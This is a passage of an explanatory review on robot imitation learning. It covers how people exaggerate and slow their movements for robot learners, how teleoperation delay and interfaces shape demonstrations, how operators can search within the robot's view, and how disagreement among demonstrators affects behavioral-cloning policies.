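Making the goal clear early in a movement matters less for a learner that trains on complete recordings, because it will see which cup the hand picks up. Early clarity helps such a learner only if the end of the recording leaves the goal unclear, for instance because the hand blocks the camera's view of the cups. It matters more to a person who is clearing a table with a robot and has to react before the robot's hand arrives, or to a robot that has to help while a person is still moving.

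Demonstrators also need to know what movements the learner will predict. People's expectations were hard to guess even for a robot reaching for a bottle. In another of Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, with 432 people, some participants imagined how a dot, a person or a two-armed robot named HERB would reach for one of two objects, then rated how well a video matched what they had imagined. The straight reach matched better for the dot and the person, but the exaggerated reach matched at least as well for HERB. When the experimenters asked five more people what they would expect HERB to do, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to get past the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. Demonstrators have even less information about what movements a neural network would predict for a human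 arm.

Other participants in this experiment stopped the videos when they knew the goal. Overall they did better with the exaggerated reaches, but the effect was small, and it was weaker for the human arm than for the dot or HERB. People who watched the human arm usually got the goal right but took longer to stop the video. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them less sure. If so, a human demonstrator has less room to exaggerate than a robot does, at least in front of human observers. A machine trained on recordings of people might also become less certain, but these experiments did not test that.

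A learner that uses behavioral cloning would copy the arc. This could be risky as well as inefficient, because in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples the most legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect.

### How people move for infants and robots

Developmental psychologists have long studied how people change their movements when a baby is watching. When parents show an infant how to use an object, they make larger movements, repeat themselves, and pause more often and for longer than they do with adults. Psychologists call this *motionese*, after "motherese", the way people talk to babies. Deaf mothers similarly sign more slowly to their deaf infants than to their deaf friends, and they repeat and exaggerate the signs more.

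Robots, like infants, often can't tell what to focus on. In *People modify their tutoring behavior in robot-directed interaction for action learning*, Vollmer, Lohan and colleagues (2009) therefore asked whether people treat robots as they treat infants. Parents showed their 8- to 11-month-old infants and other adults how to stack cups. A separate group of adults showed the task to a simulated robot that looked at whatever stood out most in its view.

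People moved more slowly when teaching infants than when teaching adults, and more slowly still when teaching the robot. Their pauses, range of movement and gaze also differed significantly between the three groups. As the lesson went on, people changed their behavior differently with the robot than with infants, so they were not simply treating the robot as a baby.

The same parents taught both infants and adults, but different people taught the robot. The comparison between infants and adults is therefore more reliable than the one with the robot, where some of the extra slowness may come from differences between the teachers.

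### How a pause can show the goal

Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, tested whether slowing down and pausing help a machine by running videos of parents through a simple model of visual attention. For each place in the image, the model adds up how much it differs from its surroundings in color, brightness, edge direction, flicker and motion, then selects the places with the highest totals. It has no concept of cups, hands or tasks. When only a few things in a scene stand out in one respect, the model gives that contrast more weight, so a single moving hand gets a high total.

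Fifteen parents showed first their infant and then their spouse how to put a green, a yellow and a red cup into a blue one, in that order. Nagai and Rohlfing recorded how much of the model's attention went to the parent's face, the hands, the cups and everything else.

With infants, many parents held still just before they began and just after they finished, and watched to see whether the child was following. When a parent holds still, there is no motion to attract the model's attention, so it goes to strong colors and edges, which in this scene were on the cups. Other parents tapped the first cup on the tray before starting, which added motion without moving the cup from its starting position. Both habits drew the model's attention to the cups before and after the task. A robot that compares the two arrangements can work out that the goal was to get three cups into the blue one.

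Parents often paused their hands to speak to the infant or smile, just before or after putting one cup into another. At those moments the model's attention moved to the face. Nagai and Rohlfing suggest that a robot could use these shifts to divide the task into steps. With their spouses, parents kept moving their hands while they talked, so the face stood out less and did not mark the breaks between steps.

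The extra attention to the face during the task was statistically significant, and so was the larger part that color, brightness and edges played in drawing attention to the cups before and during the task. The extra attention to the cups before and after the task was only a trend. Every parent taught the infant first, so some of the brisker movement in front of the spouse may have come from practice.

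The model also only selects where to look. A robot that attended to the right places would still have to determine that the parent's smile is not part of stacking cups. It would also have to determine whether the final arrangement matters more than the path the hand took, which varies by task. Behavioral cloning treats a pause as an example of standing still. The next section covers how much needless motion a trained policy keeps.

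### What people do when the robot responds

In everyday teaching, the teacher reacts as the learner looks, tries and makes mistakes. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues studied this in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (2014) with a full-size humanoid robot and 59 adults who had little or no experience with robots. They excluded one person for ignoring the instructions. Each participant sat across a table from the robot and showed it eight everyday actions with objects. Four depended on how the person moved, such as wiping a window with a sponge, where the sponge's final position doesn't matter. The other four depended on the end state, such as hanging up a telephone, where the handset has to end up on the hook but can take any route.

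For half the actions, the robot responded to each demonstration by copying the object's path as exactly as it could. For the other half, it moved the object straight to where the person had put it down. Participants could then demonstrate the action again, as often as they liked. They believed that the robot was trying to replicate their movements, and in a sense it was, but it learned nothing and responded to a given action in the same way however many demonstrations it got.

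The robot's gaze also varied between participants:

- With *social* gaze, the robot followed the object with its eyes and looked up at the person before and after its own attempt. For actions where it would copy only the end state, it looked ahead to the expected end position after two seconds.
- With *random* gaze, it looked at the object, the start and end positions, the person's face and the person's resting hand in random order. The experimenters took the timing from recordings of children aged 12 to 24 months.
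- With *static* gaze, it stared at a fixed point between the person's face and the table.

The robot's gaze affected how fast people moved in their first demonstrations, before the robot had attempted anything. The demonstrations took 8.98 seconds on average with social gaze and 6.74 seconds with static gaze. With social gaze, people also moved the object more slowly (0.24 instead of 0.32 meters per second) and accelerated it more gently. Gaze had no significant effect on how much they paused, how rounded their movements were or how much space they used.

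It is less clear that people slowed down because the robot was attentive. Demonstrations in front of the randomly gazing robot took 8.89 seconds, almost as long as with social gaze, and no measure differed significantly between the two conditions. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that random gaze signals no understanding but still opens a channel of communication, so people slow down for a robot whose eyes move even if they don't follow the demonstration.

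The robot's attempts had a larger effect. When it copied the path, people gave 1.56 demonstrations per action on average, so they were often satisfied after one. When it copied only the end state, they gave 2.64. The average was highest, at 2.99, when the robot moved straight to the end position in an action where the manner mattered. This makes sense, because sliding a sponge across the table in a straight line doesn't reproduce the motion of wiping a window.

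For actions like hanging up the telephone, the experimenters had expected people to repeat the demonstration more when the robot copied their path, because copying every incidental curve is a mistake when only the end position matters. But people still repeated these actions more when the robot went straight to the end position. The averages imply about 2.3 demonstrations, compared with 1.6 when it copied the path. The paper is inconsistent about whether this smaller difference was significant. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that people may have left out needless movements from the start, so that an exact copy contained nothing wrong. They also suggest that people may have cared more than the experimenters did about the details of how they hung up the telephone. In either case, people seem to treat a faithful copy of the path as the sign that a robot has understood.

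In a companion paper from 2013, the group compared people's first and second demonstrations of the first action they taught. The second time, people emphasized the action's important parts if the robot had got it at least partly right, and simplified the action if the robot had got it wrong.

Vollmer and colleagues propose that a robot could find out what matters in an action by deliberately copying only the end state and seeing how the person reacts. If the person repeats the action with more emphasis on the movement, the manner probably matters. In their data, actions where the manner mattered already lasted longer than the other actions at the first demonstration (9.81 seconds compared with 6.58), were faster and rounder, and covered more space. Some of that difference must come from the actions themselves, since wiping a window takes more movement than putting down a handset, whoever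 is watching. The change between one demonstration and the next is better evidence of what the teacher wants to convey.

### Effort spent on robots that learn nothing

The robot in this experiment did not learn from any of its lessons, but its teachers still adapted to it. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, looked for this pattern across 20 studies of people teaching robots. They sorted the studies by when the robot's knowledge actually changed (never, once after the lesson, at intervals during it, or continuously) and compared this with what the teacher could see.

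Teachers cannot see changes in a robot's internal model, so they judge whether it is learning by its behavior. Scripted movements, a gaze that follows the action or a quick response were enough to make people exaggerate their actions, change their timing and modify their demonstrations, even when nothing they did had a lasting effect on the robot. Dallas and colleagues describe this as a one-sided loop in which the teacher's effort builds up while the robot stays the same. None of the 20 systems spent all its time learning. The robot with the social gaze came closest to appearing to do so, although it did not learn at all.

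Only three of the 20 studies, including the experiment with the sponge and the telephone, support the claim that teachers adapt to robots that learn nothing. The review was also not systematic, since Dallas and colleagues took the studies from the reference list of a single earlier paper. Its conclusion agrees, though, with what Khan and colleagues saw when people carefully taught graspability to a robot that only followed movement with its gaze. The claim that people *can* adapt to a robot that isn't learning is secure, but the review can't show how often they do so outside the laboratory.

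Such behavior from the robot can still improve the teaching. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot either stood still between demonstrations or moved to a new position. In both conditions, it learned only once, after the session. People who saw the robot move placed more importance on giving varied demonstrations, and their data were more varied and produced better performance. The movement did not reflect what the robot had learned, but it reminded people that the robot would have to act from different places. Dallas and colleagues recommend that designers match such cues to the real learning process, unless they mean to influence the teacher in this way.

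A robot that seems to be learning could also make its teacher complacent. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2020), people watched a simulated demonstrator teach physical skills to simulated robots. Some robots directed their attention to the part of the demonstrator's body that was moving least predictably, some roughly mimicked the demonstrator's movements, some did both, and some stood still. None had a learning algorithm. People thought the robots that responded were more capable learners and expected more of them, and mimicry had a stronger effect than attention. They also thought the demonstrations suited the robot better when it mimicked, though all the demonstrations were equally good. The participants only watched, so the experiment does not show that they would have taught differently. But a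 teacher who thinks the robot is capable and the demonstrations are fine has less reason to improve them.

People might also make an effort for a robot out of fairness, because it made an effort for them. Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, in *A Humanoid Robot’s Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners’ Commitment*, tested this on 35 people who took turns teaching and being taught by iCub, a humanoid robot. The robot demonstrated sequences of five movements, and most people needed to see each sequence twice. In one block of trials the robot was patient and took 39% longer over the repetition, while in the other it rushed and took 25% less time. Between these lessons, the participants taught the robot five-letter words by drawing them in the air with a finger. In five of every six trials the robot said it hadn't understood and asked to see the word again. The experimenters had scripted these failures,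 so this robot wasn't learning either.

Vignolo and colleagues measured how much people slowed down, and how much longer they paused, when they drew a word a second time. Comparing the two drawings guards against simple mirroring, in which people just match the robot's pace. They predicted that people would slow down and pause more in the patient block, but over the whole experiment, patience had no significant effect on speed and a marginal effect on pauses.

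The order of the blocks mattered. In the first block, both groups slowed down for the second drawing and added about a third of a second of pauses, whether the robot was patient or rushing. In the second block, people whose robot had gone from rushing to patient still slowed down and added 0.28 seconds of pauses, but people whose robot had gone from patient to rushing no longer slowed down and added only 0.01 seconds.

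Vignolo and colleagues take this as evidence that people reciprocate a robot's effort and are especially sensitive to whether that effort is rising or falling. But they had not predicted that order would matter, and they ask for a replication. No pairwise difference between conditions was clearly significant. The results also fit a simpler account, in which people make an effort for any new pupil, tire of it after a while, and tire faster when the pupil has started to rush them. Participants do not seem to have noticed the change in their own teaching. When asked how much they felt they had taught the robot and helped it with difficult words, they gave answers that did not differ significantly between the patient and the rushing blocks.

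## Demonstrating within the limits of the robot's cameras and body

The teachers in the previous section moved their own hands in front of a robot. Many robots learn from *teleoperation* instead, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while the system records its camera images and joint movements. This removes most of the ability gap, but the person has to use the robot's arms, see through its cameras and work with a delay.

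Operators usually need practice to do this well. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) call this "inverse" adaptation in *ImMimic* because the person adapts to the robot. They point out that ordinary videos of people lack it, since the people in them do not have a robot in mind.

### Steering through the robot

Most of the evidence on how teleoperation changes people's movements comes from the Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. The team belongs to the robot maker AgiBot and builds teleoperation systems, so it has a stake in concluding that good ones matter.

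A robot may be able to reach a cup, but not from the side where a person would grasp it. In computer models of humanoid robots, the right arm could reach at most 55% of the positions in a vertical slice through the shoulder, and only 41% of the combinations of position and tool direction. The operator makes up for this with extra movements, such as bending the robot's waist.

The layout of the controls also matters. If a pair of hand controllers drives every part of the robot, the operator has to switch modes and move the base, waist, head and arms one after another. The Maniformer team compared three layouts on two tasks, running each combination 30 times. The table gives median times.

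| Control layout | Pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind | Wipe two areas of a table |
|---|---|---|
| Hand controllers for everything | 35.7 s | 27.0 s |
| The same, but software positions the waist | 26.7 s | 19.3 s |
| The same, and a headset steers the base and head | 16.7 s | 15.3 s |

Even with a good layout, novices tend to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements. Over five to seven weeks, six operators working from ordinary screens went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. These figures come from the company's logs, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from skill rather than other changes during those weeks.

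Video delay changes how operators move. They see where the gripper was a moment ago, so they overshoot the target, wait for the picture to catch up and then move back. In a simulation, operators took about 13 seconds to bring the gripper to a target two centimeters across. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled that to 26 seconds, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to 62. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds made little difference.

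Operators also have to correct their movements when the robot is in contact with an object. A door handle moves in an arc, and a robot that rigidly follows the operator's commands will pull against the hinge unless those commands trace the arc exactly. An experienced operator opened the door in 83% of 30 trials with rigid control and in every trial with control that yields to contact.

No interface avoids all these problems. *Open TeleDex* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off. When the operator moves a second arm by hand and the robot copies it, the robot is precise and responds quickly, but the equipment is expensive and fits only one robot model. Virtual reality headsets and controllers are cheaper and more flexible, but they add tracking errors and delay, and the operator can't feel what the robot touches.

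### How much of the detour the policy keeps

The recording includes the overshoots and pauses. The Maniformer team tested how much of this a policy reproduces, using a task in which the right arm moves a block and then the left arm does the same. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each. In the first set, all the demonstrations were clean, and in the others, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. Those demonstrations had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the *jerk*, which is how quickly acceleration changes.

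| Share with detours | Wrist path, demonstrations | Wrist path, policy | Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | Jerk, policy (rad/s³) | Time taken by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 s |

From the first row to the last, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 0.215 meters and the policy's path by 0.194 meters, so the policy kept about 90% of the added distance. It kept only about 45% of the added jerk, so it smoothed the movement but still took the detours. It also took 29% longer to finish, and almost half of that slowdown was already present when only a fifth of the demonstrations had detours.

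Pauses carried over less directly. The number of long slow moments did not rise steadily with the share of detours, but the policy changed direction about three times as often with an 80% share as with no detours. Successive chunks of its planned actions also matched less well in speed. The Maniformer team suspects that the policy changes its plan from one chunk to the next because the detours pair the same situation with several different actions.

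This result comes from one task and one policy model, and the team acknowledges that some of its experiments relied on a single training run. The path got steadily longer across all four mixtures, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the 90% figure may not hold for other tasks or models.

A trained policy can also copy how hard people grip. In *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), operators used a hand-held control to pack a fragile light bulb and a heavy metal transformer in a simulation. In one version, the control locked when the simulated gripper touched something, and the operator set the force by squeezing harder. Operators gripped the bulb with 5.7 newtons on average and the transformer with 22.8, and the trained policy used 5.4 and 19.9.

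In the other version, operators had no such lock and judged the grip by eye. They squeezed the bulb with 18.5 newtons, above the 10 newtons that would break it, and the policy trained on these demonstrations broke it every time. They also controlled the gripper's width instead of its force, so the missing sense of contact may not explain the whole difference.

### Demonstrating without the robot

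Giving the person a copy of the robot's hand can avoid the delay and awkward controls. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a hand-held gripper, UMI, with a wide-angle camera near its fingers. The robot has the same fingers and camera in the same position, so the two views look almost identical. The person still has to work with two stiff fingers instead of a hand, but can move freely and feel what the gripper touches.

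In 15-minute sessions of arranging cups, the same person collected demonstrations more than three times as fast with the gripper as by teleoperation with a SpaceMouse, a kind of six-way joystick. Bare hands were about twice as fast as the gripper. When the task was tossing objects into bins, teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations.

This freedom lets people make movements that the robot can't. After recording, Chi and colleagues discarded demonstrations beyond the reach or speed of the chosen robot. For most tasks they also ran the trained policy at half the speed of the demonstrations. When they moved the cup policy to a second type of robot, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and both failures came from joints reaching their limits.

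Demonstrators also get little feedback on which situations their recordings already cover. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *EgoGuide* that training a robot with hand-held grippers sometimes takes more than five times as many demonstrations as teleoperation for similar success. They gave demonstrators an augmented-reality headset that showed, before each recording, scores for how much the current view and hand position differed from earlier ones, so that people could rearrange the objects or start from somewhere new. In a task of sorting peppers into trays, a policy trained on 200 guided demonstrations succeeded in 50% of trials, the same as one trained on 400 unguided ones.

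### Warning people about the robot's limits

The same kind of headset can also show people when they make a movement the robot can't copy. *ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 people who did three tasks with their bare hands, such as pulling a tissue out of a box. Software turned their hand movements into commands for robot arms, which the experimenters later replayed on a real robot.

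In the first round, participants saw no robot and were told to move naturally. Only 1.3% of their demonstrations worked on the real robot. In the second round, they saw a virtual robot following their hands and were told to make it do the task, and 71.1% worked. In the third round, they had the same instructions but no virtual robot, and about 33% worked. Participants said that when they could see the robot, they slowed down, changed the angle of their hands and their approach, and watched the robot's grippers instead of their own fingers.

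Everybody did the rounds in this order, and the instructions changed after the first round, so the jump from 1.3% to 71.1% combines the effects of the picture, the instructions and practice. The drop to 33% is easier to interpret because the instructions stayed the same and people had more practice by then. They probably did worse because they could no longer see the robot, although they may also have been tired.

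Replay is also a harsh test, because a replayed movement can't correct small errors the way a trained policy can. Natural movements can still be useful for training. Liu and colleagues matched 100 ordinary human demonstrations to five teleoperated ones and trained a policy on both. With one type of gripper, the success rate for picking up and placing a cube was 100%, up from 40% with the teleoperated demonstrations alone.

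*ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added explicit warnings. The headset draws a rectangle around the area the robot's camera can see, and the demonstrator has to keep the work inside it. The rectangle turns yellow if the demonstrator's hand moves faster than the robot could. If the virtual robot would hit something, the rectangle flashes blue and a controller on the demonstrator's glove vibrates.

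Twenty people tried this system and an older one, DexCap, that gives no feedback. With the warnings, the robot could replay their movements over 40% more often, and the scene stayed in view over 60% more often. A policy trained on first-time users' demonstrations of moving a ball among obstacles succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with none for DexCap. When the researchers, who knew both systems well, gave the demonstrations, the success rates were 70% and 25%. The warnings therefore seem to help even people who already know the robot's limits.

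In a smaller test by Avdiu and colleagues, five people each moved a box ten times with a virtual robot in view and ten times without one. They moved more slowly when they could see the robot. The number of recordings that exceeded its joint limits fell from 16 of 50 to 3, and the number that exceeded its speed limits fell from 29 to 11.

### Searching where the camera can see

These warnings address the ability gap, while the Maniformer team's hidden-block experiment measures the information gap. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, to one side or the other, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways. The team trained a policy on each set of demonstrations and ran each policy 30 times.

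| What the operator did | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Watched through the robot's camera, but already knew where the block was and reached for it | 53% | 40% |
| Watched through the robot's camera, leaned the robot over to find the block, then reached for it | 100% | 60% |

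Guessing between two arms would give 50%. The first result is unsurprising because the operator saw something the camera did not. In the second case, the operator saw exactly what the robot saw, but this made almost no difference because the operator was acting on memory. At the moment of choosing, the recorded images looked the same whether the block was on the left or the right. If the operator reached left in half the recordings and right in the other half, a cloned policy can do no better than give each arm a probability of one half.

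If the demonstration starts with leaning over to look, the right first move is the same wherever the block is, so the policy can learn it from the opening image. The block is then in view by the time the policy has to choose an arm, so the policy learns both to search and to use what it finds. The same problem arises when people write text for a language model using facts the model lacks, which a later section covers.

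The improvement in choosing the arm is far too large to be chance. With 30 trials each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 53% and 100% runs from 27 to 64 percentage points. The result for picking and placing is weaker, because 12 and 18 successes out of 30 could differ by chance.

Searching also does not seem to have made the policy better at handling the block. If every success came with the correct arm, the three policies succeeded in about 67%, 75% and 60% of the runs when they chose it. The benefit came from choosing the correct arm, and the last policy still failed in 12 of its 30 runs.

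An experiment with a different task and robot also supports the idea of searching on camera. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had operators steer a robot arm to fit pegs of various shapes into matching holes. For some demonstrations, software hid the hole's shape on the operator's screen but kept it in the recording. The operator had to try different positions until the peg went in. Depending on the shape, this took 1.2 to 2.8 times as many steps as when the operator could see it.

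The researchers trained policies on a square and a star and tested them on shapes they had not seen. The policy fitted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an ellipse in 17% when the operators could see the hole during the demonstrations, compared with 100% and 96% when they could not. Operators who can see a star-shaped hole turn the peg straight to the correct angle, which teaches the policy about stars, while those who can't see it have to search for the angle, a method that also works for other shapes.

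Zisselman and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse a cloned policy does than an ideal one across a whole family of tasks. Part of this bound grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $I$ is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and $m$ is the number of different tasks demonstrated. Halving what the demonstrator knows reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The proof assumes a fixed menu of actions, so it does not strictly cover a robot arm, which moves continuously.

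Longer demonstrations also contain more data, which could have explained the benefit. The researchers tested this in a maze game by adding more ordinary demonstrations until the total number of steps matched. The policy trained on them still did poorly on new mazes.

Hiding too much from the operators does harm. When the researchers covered the operators' view with heavy visual noise instead of hiding the hole, the operators succeeded in only 58% of their own attempts, and the policy succeeded with the plus-shaped peg 21% of the time.

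In the peg experiment the robot had more information than the operator, while in the first two hidden-block conditions it had less. In both experiments, it helped that the operator found the answer during the recording instead of knowing it beforehand.

A robot with a movable camera can also copy where people look. For *ActiveUMI*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded demonstrators' head movements and trained a policy to move a head camera in the same way. Over ten trials per task, the policy succeeded 70% of the time on average, an improvement of 38% over a fixed head camera and 44% over wrist cameras alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to point the camera at what the task required and, more simply, that a moving camera reproduces the shifting viewpoint of the recordings. Xu and colleagues chose a fixed camera for their robot because they think people often move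 their heads unintentionally. Neither group tested whether people look around differently when they know a robot will copy them.

### Which extra movements to keep

Searching for an object and taking a detour both make a demonstration longer, so length alone cannot distinguish a helpful adaptation from a harmful one. An automatic filter for long paths could easily discard recordings in which the operator leaned over to look. The Maniformer team recommends judging demonstrations by their path, smoothness and duration as well as their success, while keeping movements that gather information.

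A better test is whether the movement would still be necessary with a perfect interface. Without a delay, the operator would not overshoot the target. The remedy is therefore to reduce the delay and keep the overshoots out of the training data. But the operator would still have to lean over to find the block, because the robot will have to do the same when it works alone. Slowing down to stay within the robot's speed limits also passes this test, but only for that robot. A faster robot trained on the same recordings would learn to move more slowly than it needs to.

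## Getting many demonstrators to act alike

A company that needs thousands of demonstrations has to hire many people, and they won't all do the task the same way. One operator reaches across the table and then down to a part, while another reaches down and then across. Both pick it up, probably without thinking about which path to take. But a policy trained on both sets of recordings can do worse than one trained on either set alone.

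### Two good routes and a bad average

Suppose demonstrators are driving a robot towards a post. Half steer 30 degrees left, half steer 30 degrees right, and nobody hits the post. The learner outputs a single steering angle, and training minimizes the squared difference between that angle and the demonstrator's. A policy that always steers left has no error on half of the examples and an error of $60^2 = 3600$ on the rest, which averages 1,800. A policy that goes straight has an error of $30^2 = 900$ on every example, so training favors it even though it hits the post.

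Researchers call each distinct way of doing a task a *mode*. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes around obstacles. A policy that averaged the demonstrations failed every time on all four tasks. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot, where the demonstrations contained two ways of grasping tissue.

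A learner can instead represent several ways of doing the task. If a robot approaching a post chose from a menu of left, straight and right, it could give left and right a probability of one half each and never go straight. But if it chose again at every step, it might alternate between left and right until it was too close to the post to turn. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a policy that starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a whole sequence of movements. Different noise can lead to a different route, and the robot follows each route for several steps before it plans again. In a simulated task where the robot could push a T-shaped block from either side, the policy used both sides about equally often and stuck to one side within each run. Two older methods favored one side, and a third could not stick to either.

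Such policies still have trouble when there are many routes. A neural network usually turns similar noise into similar movements, so some of the noise between what leads left and what leads right will lead into the post, unless the network's output changes very sharply at the border. More routes mean more borders. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the policies that Datres and colleagues tested reproduced nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for city driving could turn both left and right where the demonstrators had done both, but that its driving could be inconsistent. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) changes how training pairs noise with movements, so that the policy keeps more of the demonstrated modes.

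A learner doesn't have to keep every mode, though. On the tissue task, one policy learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded in 85% of runs. Real disagreement may also be rarer in the data than researchers had assumed. In five standard simulation benchmarks, including the one with the T-shaped block, Datres and colleagues estimated an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation, and policies that average the demonstrated actions remained competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) concludes that diffusion and similar policies do well on common benchmarks because they compute an action in several supervised steps, with some randomness in training, not because they capture several modes.

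### Action divergence and diversity

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) gives a more general account of what makes demonstrations easy to copy. It uses *action divergence*, which is how much the learner's choice of action differs from the demonstrator's in the same situation. Action divergence does not measure how much demonstrators disagree with each other, but disagreement tends to increase it, because a learner that sees each situation only a few times cannot work out how often people choose each action.

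Belkhale and colleagues proved that action divergence limits how far the learner can drift away from the situations in the demonstrations:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_A, \rho_E) \;\le\; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (H - t)\; D_t$$

Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ are the situations the learner and the demonstrator get into, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, $H$ is the number of steps in the task, and $D_t$ is the average action divergence at step $t$. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the start counts ten times as much as the same mismatch with ten steps left, because the learner has more steps left in which to drift.

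The demonstrator can lower the divergence by acting the same way every time. Belkhale and colleagues add that a demonstrator who knows how the learner represents actions can choose actions that fit. Even a perfectly consistent expert may be hard to copy if the learner cannot represent what the expert does.

*State diversity* is the range of situations in the recordings. Earlier work mostly tried to increase it, since a learner that has seen more situations is less likely to face one it can't handle. *Transition diversity* is the range of situations that can follow from the same action in the same situation, for instance because a wheel sometimes slips. It also increases state diversity, even when the demonstrator acts consistently.

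Belkhale and colleagues compared the two sources of variety by using programs as demonstrators on two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added random noise either to the program's choice of action or to the movement that followed. Both kinds of noise spread the demonstrations over the same range of situations. When the noise was in the movement, every recorded action was still right for where the robot had ended up, and the policies generally improved as the noise increased, until it grew too large on the nut task. Noise in the actions produced worse policies than the same amount of noise in the movement. The difference was moderate with many demonstrations and large with few, because random errors cancel out over a thousand examples but not over ten.

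Demonstrators should therefore vary the situation but respond to it in the same way. For example, the nut could start in a different place each time, while everyone picks it up by the handle.

### One operator compared with six

The best-known data on human demonstrators comes from robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations by teleoperation. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators gave another 50 each. The table shows success rates on the square nut task for plain behavioral cloning and for a version whose network also uses earlier observations.

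| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 79% | 84% |
| 300 from all six operators | 53% | 78% |
| 100 from the two experienced operators | 59% | 66% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two adequate operators | 57% | 74% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 47% | 73% |

Plain cloning did much better with one operator than with six, despite having 100 fewer demonstrations. Adding less skilled operators' demonstrations to those of the experienced pair also made it worse, but improved the network with memory. Whether extra demonstrators hurt performance therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the demonstrators.

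Newer policies reduced the difference further. Chi and colleagues trained policies on camera images from the same recordings and averaged the results over the last stages of training, which gives lower figures than the best results in the table. On the nut task, the older network with memory succeeded in 59% of runs when trained on one operator's demonstrations and 38% when trained on those of all six, while Diffusion Policy succeeded in 92% and 84%. On a harder task, in which two robot arms pass a hammer to each other, the older network fell from 62% to 24% and Diffusion Policy from 93% to 69%. Diffusion Policy did better with six operators than the older network did with one, but it still lost 8 points on the nut task and 24 on the hammer task.

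These comparisons do not show how much of the loss comes from disagreement, because the six operators differed in skill as well as in method, and the inexperienced ones were slower and clumsier. Belkhale and colleagues tried to separate these factors by measuring how much the actions varied in similar situations. On the nut task, the inexperienced operators' demonstrations were more than twice as long as the single expert's, but their actions varied slightly less (0.061 compared with 0.073). Policies trained on their demonstrations still succeeded in 2% of runs, compared with 58% for policies trained on the expert's. The researchers noticed that the inexperienced operators grasped different parts of the nut, and they suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses such differences. They may be right, but then these data support the case for consistency less clearly than the added-noise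 experiments do.

### Teaching newcomers the first operator's method

If differences in method do harm, the people collecting the data can ask demonstrators to agree on one. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tested this in a setting where one operator's demonstrations come first and other people add to them later. They trained five networks on the first operator's demonstrations and used them to score every action $a$ that a newcomer takes in a situation $s$:

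$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\; 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the action that the networks predict, and the novelty of a situation is how much the five predictions differ. For the square nut task, $\lambda$ was 0.4 and $\eta$ was 0.05. In a familiar situation, an action whose squared difference from the prediction is 0.1 scores 0.75, and one whose squared difference is 0.4 or more scores 0. In an unfamiliar situation, every action scores 1, because the first operator has not shown what to do there.

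Gandhi and colleagues first used the score to filter existing robomimic recordings. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations from the expert succeeded in 38.7% of runs. Adding 50 from one of the adequate operators lowered this to 27.3%, and removing the incompatible actions brought it back to 37.3%. Filtering did not help when the task was to put a hammer in a drawer, where one operator's five demonstrations cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4% with or without the filter. A policy with a separate mode for each of the two operators did not solve the problem either.

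They then built an interface that guides people while they demonstrate:

- Before starting, the newcomer practices three times and watches five examples of the first operator's method.
- During the demonstration, an indicator is green when the current action is compatible and red when it is not.
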